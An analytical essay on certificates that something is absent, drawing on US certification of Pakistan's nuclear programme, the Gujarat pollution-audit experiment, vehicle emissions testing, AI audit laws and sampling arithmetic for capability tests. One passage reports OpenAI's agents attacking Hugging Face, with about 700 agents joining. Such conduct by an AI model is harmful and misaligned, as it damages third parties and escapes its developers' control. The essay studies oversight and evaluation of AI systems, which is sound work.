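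In July 1987 US customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani national who was trying to buy beryllium and a special steel used in enrichment centrifuges. The next month Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90%. Zia laughed this off and said that the US government "will have to accept my word".

By November Shultz was recommending that Reagan certify again. Adelman replied in a memo to the president, *Certification on Pakistan* (Adelman, 1987), asking him to delay to keep up pressure on Pakistan over enrichment and smuggling. The National Security Archive's summary of this memo mentions no argument about the word "possess", so the evidence on that point remains the memo of June 1986.

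Reagan signed the certification on 17 December 1987. The same day, a jury convicted Pervez on five counts, one of them for false end-use statements about the steel. A month later Reagan had to apply the Solarz amendment, which cuts off aid to governments that smuggle nuclear goods out of the United States. He formally confirmed that Pakistan had meant to use the material to make a nuclear explosive device, and then waived the penalty on security grounds.

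### False, or true because the word was narrow?

The case that the certificates were false rests on the administration's own definition of possessing a device. By 1986 Pakistan had bomb-grade uranium and, according to many reports that Pressler lists, a tested Chinese bomb design. ABC News had reported in 1985 that Pakistan had also tested a firing mechanism without nuclear material. If Pakistan could quickly put these together, it possessed a device under the definition officials had agreed on.

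A memo from June 1983 showed only that the State Department knew of an active weapons project. After its release, the Los Angeles Times (1992) called the aid an apparent violation of the law, but under the amendment the aid depended on whether the country possessed a weapon. Glenn's wording, which the administration had defeated, would have stopped the aid because of the project alone.

The certificates may have been literally true even on the broader definition. Enriched uranium leaves a centrifuge as a gas and has to be turned into metal and machined into a core before it can go into a bomb. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said in 1991 that Pakistan had machined six warheads in July 1990. If he was right, and if those were the first, Pakistan lacked a necessary element at each of the five signings and acquired it shortly before Bush stopped certifying.

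Pakistan used a narrower reading, under which it had no bomb because it had not assembled one. Pressler objected that, by this logic, a country could own hundreds of weapons and still count as having none if it left the last screw on each casing loose. He pointed out that the United States had stored its bombs in separate parts in the 1950s, and that even the State Department accepted that a country could possess a bomb before assembling it. American officials who relied only on the lack of assembly would have ignored the definition in Adelman's memo.

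Some officials seem to have relied on uncertainty. Late in 1987 an administration official told the Los Angeles Times that "there's no way we can confirm" that Pakistan had nuclear weapons. But the president was certifying that Pakistan had no device, and being unable to confirm that it had one does not show that it had none. The statute made this reasoning easier by not saying how sure he had to be.

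The papers show that senior officials knew about the bomb-grade uranium, believed Zia was lying, and from 1986 had a definition of possession that put the certificate in doubt. They leave open whether Pakistan had every element of a device on any of the five dates, what Reagan himself believed, and whether officials still used the 1986 definition in later years. The papers on 1987 come mostly from Adelman's agency, which lost the argument. When the National Security Archive published them, it was still asking the government to release the memo in which Shultz argued against penalising Pakistan. On this evidence, the claim that Pakistan had no device was doubtful from 1986, but nobody has proved it false.

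The claim about aid looks worse. All five presidential letters to Congress used a passage, printed in Pressler's exhibits, that called American aid the most effective means of dissuading Pakistan from acquiring a bomb. Officials kept using it as Pakistan broke its promises and then produced bomb-grade uranium. Pressler argued that cutting off aid did more, because Pakistan then stopped making highly enriched uranium. Pakistan's foreign secretary partly supported him in February 1992, saying that the country had frozen its programme in part to win back American aid (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Still, proving the letters' claim false would require showing how far Pakistan would have got without the aid.

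### The certifier gains from a yes

In the Pakistan case, the president's own Afghan policy depended on the fact he was certifying. The State Department's notes for briefing Congress in July 1987 show this incentive directly, warning against "weakening the President's hand" in talks with Moscow on Afghanistan.

The timing of the lapse is weaker evidence. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, which made Pakistan less important to Washington, but Bush still certified that October. By the time he refused, in the autumn of 1990, the reports about Pakistan's nuclear programme had also become more alarming. Either change could explain his refusal.

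The same motive exists wherever a firm vouches for its own product, as Volkswagen did for its diesel engines, or pays the auditor who checks its accounts. An AI developer also has this motive when it tests its own model before a launch, because it has to add safeguards or delay the launch unless the tests rule out a dangerous capability.

People who have worked at AI companies have described commercial pressure on safety. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The next month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned in an open letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". These statements come from critics and are evidence of a motive for false certification, but neither identifies a false test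 result.

### The relying party may want a yes too

Congress was the relying party, and some of its members objected. Senator Alan Cranston argued in 1987 that Pakistan would go on helping the Afghan guerrillas for its own reasons, with or without American money. Two senior members of the House foreign affairs committee asked Reagan to suspend the aid. But other members thought the war mattered more. By Pressler's count, Congress authorised special waivers for Pakistan eight times. He defended his amendment as a compromise that had let the Afghan effort continue, since aid might otherwise have ended in 1985.

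The certificate let members of Congress who wanted neither a Pakistani bomb nor a Soviet victory vote for the aid and leave the president to say whether Pakistan had a bomb. But Congress also resisted Reagan. It let the Symington waiver expire in autumn 1987, which halted new aid for a time, and then renewed it for two and a half years instead of the six he wanted.

A ministry that buys an AI model may feel similarly about the certificate. By the time the certificate arrives, officials have usually announced the project and would have to explain cancelling the purchase. They may also want a capability close to the one they are asking the supplier to rule out, since a model that is good at finding weaknesses in a network is useful for defending one. This is an inference from how Congress behaved. The public complaints about commercial pressure in AI are about developers and include little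 about their customers.

### Refusal is costly now, and error later

A president who refused to certify would have stopped aid to Pakistan immediately and in public. Even Adelman, who wanted to put pressure on Pakistan, admitted that Zia might reduce his help to the Afghan rebels to show his independence, that Congress might overreact, and that Washington might have to back down. A mistaken certification would have caused no trouble until someone discovered a bomb, perhaps under another president.

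Events after 1990 show how visible a refusal to certify can be. Five years later, Pakistan and the United States were still arguing about the aircraft and the $650 million. Congress passed a provision that lets the president excuse Pakistan from paying to store the equipment it had bought but never received.

Representative James Leach said in 1987 that the Solarz amendment put the administration "so much on the spot that a national security waiver is virtually inevitable". He suggested intermediate sanctions, such as a partial cut in aid. The Pressler Amendment also allowed only full aid or none, and that choice gives the certifier a strong reason to find that the condition is met.

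Investors, staff and competitors can see within days that an AI developer has postponed a launch. OpenAI acknowledged the competitive pressure in April 2025, when it revised its framework for managing dangerous capabilities. The company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

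An error may take months to appear. If an outsider eventually finds the prompts and tools that bring out the capability, the developer can reply that its testers used the best methods of the time. The buyer can help the developer lose less by giving an honest "no" if it offers an option between acceptance and cancellation. For example, it could pay part of the price and use the model on an isolated network while testing continues.

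### Not looking protects the signer

American intelligence agencies investigated Pakistan's nuclear programme thoroughly and found a great deal, so the case is a poor example of a certifier who does not look. According to the Wilson Center's survey, American officials feared that if Pakistan told them the truth about its programme, they would no longer be able to certify. They could still sign while accusing Zia of lying, but not after he had confessed.

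Officials also seem to have preferred that some evidence stay hidden. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reports that an official of Adelman's agency suspected the State Department of influencing the outcome of an earlier smuggling trial for fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan. The department's lawyers denied allegations of interference. In the Pervez case, State Department lawyers considered whether the president could delay applying the Solarz amendment until the criminal proceedings had finished. Congressman Stephen Solarz answered that Congress had meant the president to act once the evidence made a violation more likely than not.

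Clearer evidence for this incentive has to come from cases in which the certifier controls the search, as an AI developer does. The developer decides how long the tests last, which version of the model the testers get, and how much effort goes into elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do. Testers who are hurried and have few tools will probably find nothing, and the developer can then truthfully report that result.

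In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week before a launch in May. A company spokeswoman denied that it had cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. The episode shows that a launch date can limit how thoroughly a developer looks for problems, though not that anyone wanted to miss them. Even the most detailed published test results come from the developer that set the launch date.

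### A narrow definition saves the claim

In Pakistan's case, Congress dropped "developing" from the wording and kept "possess" before anyone signed. No president could honestly have given the certificate with "developing" in it, but two presidents gave the narrower one five times. None of the released papers shows officials later narrowing the meaning of "possess" to fit new facts. In 1986 they had a fairly broad definition, and they certified anyway. But the definition did not say whether a "short period of time" for assembling a device meant hours or months, and a determined official could have exploited that ambiguity.

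AI developers often write their own definitions. A company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which it must add safeguards, and then judges whether its own model has reached that level. Suppose a model breaks into a test network after an engineer corrects one mistyped command. The developer can truthfully certify that the model did not break in unaided, and the buyer will never learn that it needed only that one correction.

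A narrow claim can be honest, and the ministry's clause in the previous section is narrow on purpose. But a narrow claim can mislead when a yes-or-no answer hides a change. The certification that Pakistan "does not possess" a device read the same in 1989 as it had in 1986. If the amendment had also required an estimate of how long Pakistan would need to assemble one, the president would have had to revise that estimate as the programme advanced. Similarly, a buyer can ask an AI supplier to report the furthest step the model reached in the attack and the least help it needed to finish.

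### What pulls the other way

Adelman warned that failing to act on Zia's broken promises put the president's credibility at risk. But concern about reputation mostly led officials in Washington to avoid a scandal. In 1987 Assistant Secretary of State Richard Murphy wrote that Zia was approaching a threshold he could not cross without "blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President". The Wilson Center's survey concludes that until 1990 Washington never let public controversy reach the point where it might force a decision to cut off aid.

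Reputation restrains a signer only if the error is likely to come out in time to hurt them. Reagan left office about twenty months before the certificates stopped. An AI supplier that hopes to sell to the same ministry for years has more to lose, if the ministry can trace a later attack to the model and the model to the certificate.

Liability played no part in the Pakistan case, because the amendment set no penalty. It should matter more to a commercial supplier, but if the buyer has to prove that the supplier knew the certificate was false, liability also gives the supplier another reason not to check.

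The third restraint is staff who object. Adelman, an unusually senior one, objected in June 1986 and several times in 1987. In December 1987 the State Department's own intelligence bureau wrote that the smuggling network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". These efforts achieved little. The department apparently toughened a protest to Pakistan's ambassador after Adelman complained about its tone, and Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment but then waived it. Reagan signed the certification in December, although Adelman had suggested waiting until January. Adelman's 1986 memo did not become public for about 25 years.

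Employees of AI companies can resign and speak, though this may be expensive. OpenAI's exit agreements once threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after the press reported them in May 2024. Publicity therefore changed how the company treated its critics, but this does not show that its testers could stop a launch.

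Objections would have more effect if the relying party asked to see them. A buyer can require the supplier to attach any written dissent from the people who ran the tests, and make omitting it a breach of contract. Under such a rule, the leaders of Congress who received the certificate of October 1986 would also have received Adelman's memo.

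## Choosing and paying the certifier

A relying party that fears a false certificate can change who signs it and who pays the signer. The supplier can sign for its own product, hire an outside certifier, or accept one that the authority assigns, or the authority can do the testing itself. The people who know the product best usually have the most to lose if something is found in it, so each arrangement means accepting less knowledge or less independence.

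| Arrangement | Cost | Expertise | Access | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier signs for itself | Lowest for the authority | Knows the product best | Complete | Loses the sale if it finds the thing |
| Supplier hires an outside certifier | Supplier pays and can shop for a low fee | Depends on whom it hires | Whatever the supplier allows or the law requires | Certifier wants the supplier to hire it again |
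| Authority assigns a certifier | A proper fee, plus the work of running a list | Limited to the bodies on the list | Contract or law has to guarantee it | Smaller, though the supplier can still offer a bribe or other work |
| Authority tests | Permanent staff and equipment | Often hard to recruit | Strong if the law gives a right of entry | No fee from the supplier, but the authority may want the deal |

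Self-certification makes sense when the authority can cheaply catch a lie later, or when a lie would do little damage. In more serious cases, the authority usually makes the supplier hire an outsider, which many laws call an independent audit. Factories in India provide unusually good evidence on how this works.

### Who audits the factories of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and sent its report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

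To guard against collusion, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Even so, by 2009 hardly anyone trusted the reports. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $210, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At the lower price, an auditor could hardly have taken all the samples. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back their audit work or given it up for consulting.

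Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) worked with the regulator to test new audit rules in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, which the Quarterly Journal of Economics published in 2013. The study covered all 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to audits by private firms. Most of the plants were textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

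Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Engineering colleges also made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings to see whether the auditors had reported truthfully. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets, usually within about a week.

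In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. They scored each auditor on how far its readings were from those of the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, for research only. At these plants, an auditor's report was 29 percentage points more likely than the back-check to show that the plant met the limit for a given pollutant. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%.

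The readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys show how the auditors cheated. Under the old rules, 73% of the reported readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of the back-checks were. Under the new rules, 39% of reports fell in that band, against 14% of back-checks. So the new rules did not eliminate false readings just below the limit, though by the end of the experiment the reports were no longer biased when averaged over all pollutants.

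Laziness explains part of the misreporting. Some auditors reported very clean plants as just within the limit, presumably because that was easier than taking a sample. But under the old rules, auditors misreported most on the pollutants for which the regulator most often cited plants. These were mainly water pollutants, which are cheaper to sample than air pollutants, so auditors who only wanted to save effort would have invented the air readings first.

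Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in 2010, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants to which the researchers had assigned it than at plants that had hired it, which suggests that the new rules did not work simply by bringing in more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.165 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

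The fall in pollution came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where the plant exceeded it tenfold. This suggests that an honest report put mainly very dirty plants at risk of closure or losing power, and many of the others seem to have preferred risking a fine to paying to clean up.

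### Why no single change gets the credit

Every plant under the new rules got all three changes (randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks), so comparing the two groups measures the effect of the package. To measure the effect of random assignment alone, the researchers would have needed a third group of plants with assigned auditors and no back-checks, and further groups for the other changes.

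One might hope to divide the credit roughly, but the model in the paper suggests that the changes depend on each other. Suppose the regulator discovers a false report with probability q and then strikes the auditor off. Let V be the value of the future business that the auditor would lose, and L the extra business it gains from being known as lenient. A plant that wants a false report has to offer the auditor at least

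qV − L

on top of the normal fee. The plant will do so if this costs less than the fine that an honest report would bring, and less than cleaning up. When q is close to zero the sum is negative, so the auditor will lie without any bribe.

In an invented example, V is 100,000 rupees, L is 10,000 and the fine is 30,000. Under the old rules q is 1%, so the auditor risks an expected loss of 1,000 rupees to gain 10,000 and lies without a bribe. If back-checks raise q to 20%, the expected loss rises to 20,000, and the auditor wants a bribe of 10,000 to cover the difference. The plant pays it, because the fine is three times as much and cleaning up would cost even more.

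If q stays at 1% but a central pool pays the auditor a flat fee, the plant can no longer make payment depend on the report. The auditor still lies, because it expects leniency to bring in work elsewhere. If both q and the payment method change, the auditor risks 20,000 rupees for a gain of 10,000 and the plant cannot make up the difference, so the auditor tells the truth. In this example, either change alone would have looked useless. With other numbers, one would have been enough, and the experiment cannot show whether Gujarat needed both.

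Paying auditors for accuracy began a year after the other new rules, so the separate evidence on its effect is weaker. Allowing for the trend in each group, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new rules reported distinctly higher pollution once their pay depended on accuracy. This result is reliable only if they estimated the trend correctly from two years of data. When they applied the same method to the share of readings reported as compliant, they found the opposite, which they attributed to the trend being a poor guide for a yes-or-no measure.

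The fee is a further complication because, at 45,000 rupees, it was nearly double the average of about 24,000 that plants said they paid. The researchers argue that a higher fee alone would have changed little, since an auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. That is plausible, but the study had no group of plants in which only the fee was raised.

Gujarat has since adopted part of the package. From 2015 the regulator used software to assign auditors at random, and the auditors received a set fee. But 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still only reading the audit reports and had not sent anyone to repeat the measurements. Nobody had tested this reduced version, and it fails in the invented case above.

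### When the authority sends its own inspectors

The same project also tested the fourth arrangement in the table. It hired engineers and scientists who had recently retired from the regulator to make extra visits to a random half of a larger group of plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for the funder, gives preliminary results. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 per plant a year, and citations for violations more than doubled. But closures, power cuts and other expensive sanctions hardly increased, and pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

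The best estimate was still a fall of about 0.1 standard deviations, so extra inspections may have helped a little. The researchers suspect that the regulator already knew who the worst polluters were, in which case it learned nothing from the extra visits that it was prepared to act on. An authority that does its own testing avoids the auditor's conflict of interest, but it gains little if it is reluctant to punish the violations it finds.

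Better audits were fairly cheap. The report estimates that doing the audit properly cost an extra $400 per plant a year, and back-checks another $180. It values the reduction in pollution at about $7,300 per plant, using pollution charges from China and Colombia, but calls the comparison speculative. To keep the pool filled, the researchers suggested that the regulator charge the plants, which would then still pay for audits but not choose who got the money.

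### More test stations, more leniency

A wide choice of certifiers can lower standards, although authorities often hope it will keep them up. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found this effect in New York State, where private garages test cars for excess emissions. Drivers want to pass and can go to any licensed garage. State rules restrict what garages may charge for the test, so garages cannot compete much on price. But a driver who passes may come back for years of servicing and repairs, worth thousands of dollars a year to the garage.

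A study of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each additional competitor raised leniency, up to about the sixth. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

This was an observational study, so areas with many garages might have had cleaner cars. The researchers checked this and concluded that differences between vehicles were very unlikely to explain the result. Leniency rose only with the number of nearby garages that could take customers away. It also rose more for cars built before 1996, whose results are easiest to fake because New York tests them at the exhaust pipe, where a mechanic can make a temporary adjustment or test a different car. New York has tested newer cars through their onboard computers since 2004.

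New garages were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition, apparently because they had few customers and needed to attract more quickly. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competitors.

In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a pattern like Gujarat's in vehicle emissions tests. When a state tightened its limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

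In New York, restricting the price did not make testers honest, because drivers still chose who tested them. In Gujarat, where prices were unrestricted, competition drove them below the cost of a real audit. The two cases suggest that a set fee does little while the party under test can switch to another certifier. They also suggest caution about approving more certifiers unless someone other than the supplier chooses among them.

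### Who audits AI developers

In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require independent audits of AI developers. The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The comparable laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

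Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires and pays the auditor every year, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Random draw | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | Central pool | The developer |
| Repeat tests by a second body | None in practice | 20% of readings | None required |
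| Pay for accuracy | No | From the second year | No |
| Who gets the auditor's full report | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | The developer |

Under the Act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must disclose its conflicts of interest and describe its methods, and the lead auditor signs the findings. But an auditor can have a reason to pass a client even when its fee doesn't depend on the result. Auditors in Gujarat knew that a plant they failed could hire someone else, and an AI developer that dislikes its 2028 report can likewise choose a different firm for 2029.

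The ban on a financial interest is also hard to interpret because the Act does not define the term. The Act evidently allows the audit fee, but it may or may not allow a large consulting contract between the same two companies. The New York garages show how much such side business can matter.

The Act gives the auditor fairly strong rights of access. The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. But the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. That makes it harder for anyone to repeat the work later.

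The developer receives the report and within 30 days must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

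As DLA Piper (2026) points out, no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The Act exempts from public disclosure any unredacted report the state holds, so its drafters expected that officials might obtain one. Illinois gives its regulator less access than Gujarat's had under the old rules, when the auditor's report went to both the regulator and the plant.

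An Illinois audit would also be weak support for a certificate of absence, because the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, not on whether something is absent. Those duties are chiefly to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The developer sets its own capability thresholds in that framework, and the Act does not require the auditor to test a model. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance by a company whose tests were too weak to detect anything.

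California is deciding who may call themselves an AI auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to certify "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a California State Senate news report on the website of the senator behind the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes two kinds of work for auditors: checking an AI system against state law and assessing it against an advanced safety standard. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

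A certificate or a registry entry can keep out incompetent firms, and the state can revoke it if a firm is dishonest. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors needed degrees in set subjects and regular recertification, and the regulator could in principle remove them from the register. They misreported anyway, because plants chose their own auditors and almost nobody repeated the measurements. California's lists will help a relying party most if it draws a name from them itself and pays a second organisation to repeat part of the work.

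In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to be embedded within AI companies, and Anthropic committed itself to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the company can see failed tests and internal arguments that never reach a yearly report, which is an improvement on Gujarat's three visits a year.

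Evaluators also need independence from the company. If the company selects them, pays them and can end the arrangement, they have the same reasons to be lenient as the Gujarat auditor, and working every day beside the people they are judging gives them another. The pledges would be more credible if a third party chose the evaluators for a fixed term and the evaluators could send it their findings without the company's consent.

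On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its auditor can replace it without breaking any law. A party that relies on the audit could give the promise some force by requiring an external auditor in its own contract with the company, and a say in who is chosen.

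A developer can also support an evaluator financially in less obvious ways than paying a fee. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing services for the investigation for free, and METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as the attackers. OpenAI does not seem to have bought leniency, since METR published an unflattering report, which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But an evaluator that depends on such gifts can investigate only as much as the developer is willing to fund, and has reason to worry that criticism could lead the developer to refuse its next request.

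### Are there enough qualified evaluators?

A common objection to assigning evaluators is that very few organisations could do the work. Testing whether a model can break into a network takes people who understand both AI and hacking, and developers can usually pay them more than evaluators can. Some tests draw on classified information about weapons or state hacking, so evaluators need a security clearance, which only a government can grant. If only three organisations qualify, choosing among them at random may seem to make little difference.

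The shortage is real, and Gujarat's experience suggests that the way the market works can make it worse. The state's best auditors had been leaving because they could not report accurately and still make money. In both years that the researchers offered a fee that covered a proper audit, more auditors applied than they could use. AI evaluators may need a far larger increase in fees, given what developers pay. Some may also prefer an assigned job with a guaranteed fee to one that requires pleasing the client.

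Scarce experts can also do the back-checks and leave the routine work to others. In Gujarat, ordinary audit firms took the readings and the engineering colleges repeated a fifth of them. For an AI model, the developer or a general audit firm could run the full set of tests and keep complete records, while a specialist body repeats a random selection. The Illinois Act already allows some division of labour, since it accepts an auditor with experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, but it does not provide for a second body to repeat the tests.

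Choosing an evaluator at random protects its independence less with three candidates than with thirty, because each will soon be assigned to the same developer again. Random choice still removes the developer's main source of influence, because an evaluator that reports a dangerous capability this year has the same chance of next year's contract as one that reports nothing. This holds only if the developer has no veto and gives the evaluator no other business.

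Security clearances are the hardest part. The relying party can have cleared government staff run the tests that depend on secrets and an outside body do the rest. But the outside evaluators then cannot vouch for the classified results, and the government may be the customer for the model. A second cleared team, from an agency with no stake in the purchase, would reduce that problem by repeating a sample of the classified tests. Reading documents on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows, protects trade secrets but does not replace a clearance. If the developer also restricts note-taking, the contract should require the evaluator's working papers to stay sealed on site, where a back-checker can use them.

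The buyer need not bear these costs. The Gujarat researchers proposed a charge on the plants, and a government could charge large AI developers in the same way. The money raised would have to cover computing as well as salaries, or evaluators would keep asking developers for free credits.

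## Testing for absence by sampling, measurement and inspection

A tester who is free to report the truth still has to decide how many items to examine and how much to conclude from a clean result. The arithmetic is easy when the tester can choose items at random and the test usually detects what the tester is looking for. A shipment of computer chips comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but sealed containers on a military base and the software in a phone network are much harder cases.

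### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose that a share r of the cameras in a very large delivery come from a banned maker. An inspector who picks one camera at random has a chance of 1 − r of getting a permitted one. If she picks n cameras independently, the chance that all of them are permitted is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If she finds no banned camera, she can work out how large r could be before such a clean run became implausible. The usual cut-off is 5%, so she solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small r the solution is about

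r = 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an inspector tests 100 cameras and finds none that are banned, the 95% upper bound on r, the share of banned cameras, is about 3%. With 300 cameras it is about 1%. The bound means that if r were higher than 3/n, the inspector would have found a banned camera at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that r is below 3/n.

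The same equation gives the sample size she needs. To have a 95% chance of catching a delivery in which 1% of the cameras come from the banned maker, she has to examine 299 cameras. If her test misses one banned camera in five, the chance that a randomly picked camera is banned and detected falls from 1% to 0.8%, and she needs 373. If it misses half of them, she needs 598. A larger sample can make up for a mediocre test only if the test misses cameras at random. If the maker has put another firm's label on its cameras and she only reads labels, she won't find them however many she examines.

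The formula also assumes that the cameras are picked randomly and independently. If the supplier decides which crates to open, 299 clean cameras are evidence about those crates only. Banned cameras may also arrive in whole cartons, and then testing 299 cameras from ten cartons provides little more evidence than ten separate tests.

The numbers change for a small delivery because the inspector does not put cameras back after examining them. If 10 cameras in a delivery of 1,000 are banned, a sample of 258 gives her the 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one is banned, she has to examine 950. Sampling works for contamination that matters in bulk, but when a single item can do the harm, as with a nuclear weapon, the inspector has to examine nearly everything or find another way to narrow the search.

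### The invented example: what a clean test tells the ministry

In the invented example, the supplier certifies that its model completes a defined network attack in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. The test plan therefore needs at least 299 attempts, all of which must fail. If the ministry allows one success, the plan needs at least 473 attempts.

Before agreeing to this test, the supplier should calculate how likely it is to fail even if its certificate is true. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts satisfies the claim, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a success, so its supplier would usually fail. The ministry can reduce that risk by paying for more attempts and allowing a few successes.

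More attempts do not help if the testers' prompts and tools cannot bring out the capability. The ministry therefore also needs to know how often the whole test would miss a model that more skilled users could get to carry out the attack.

Suppose its experts think there is a 20% chance, before any test, that the model has the capability. The test misses the capability 20% of the time when it is present, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent, perhaps because someone set up the test server badly. For 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

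| | Test reports the capability | Test is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Model lacks it | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 models with a clean result, 40 have the capability, so a clean result leaves a 5% chance that the model has it. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.05.

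False alarms barely change this figure, which would be 4.8% without them. They matter much more to the supplier, because 40 of the 200 models that fail the test do not have the capability. The ministry should therefore investigate a failed result further before it cancels a $100 million contract.

Suppose a second team tests the models that passed, using its own methods but with the same error rates. Of the 40 models that wrongly passed the first test, 8 pass again, along with 722 of the 760 that lack the capability. The chance that a model has the capability despite passing both tests is therefore 8 in 730, or about 1%. If the second team repeats the first team's method, the same 800 models pass and the chance stays at 5%. Real teams usually fall between these cases. If half of the 40 pass again because both tests share a weakness, and the second team misses a fifth of the rest, the chance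 is about 3%.

The 20% starting figure is a judgement, and the supplier will say that it is too high. If the starting figure were 50%, one clean test would leave a 17% risk and two independent clean tests would leave 4%. But the parties do not have to agree on an exact starting figure. If the ministry can accept a 2% risk, one clean test is enough only if the starting chance is below about 9%, while two independent clean tests are enough if it is anything up to nearly a third. The supplier then has to argue only about whether the starting chance for its model is above or below those limits.

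### Testing chips bound for China

A US export rule combines laboratory sampling with several promises that laboratory tests could not check. Until January 2026, US officials normally refused licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. They now decide case by case on chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued the rule.

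A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance, a standard measure of computing power, is less than 21,000 and it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also provide the nine certifications listed in paragraph (dd)(1) of the rule. Without them, or a commitment to supply them before export, officials still start from a presumption of refusal.

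| Item | What the exporter certifies or supplies | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| i | Units shipped to US customers, five performance figures, and reasons for any change in specification | Sales records and laboratory tests |
| ii | Enough US supply, with no delay to US orders and no diversion of factory capacity | Order books and factory contracts |
| iii | Computing power sent to China and Macau is at most half of that shipped to US customers for the same product | Sales and export records |
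| iv | No military, military-intelligence or weapons use, no barred parties, and no remote access for them | The buyer's later conduct |
| v | A description of how the buyer screens its customers | Inspection of the buyer's procedures |
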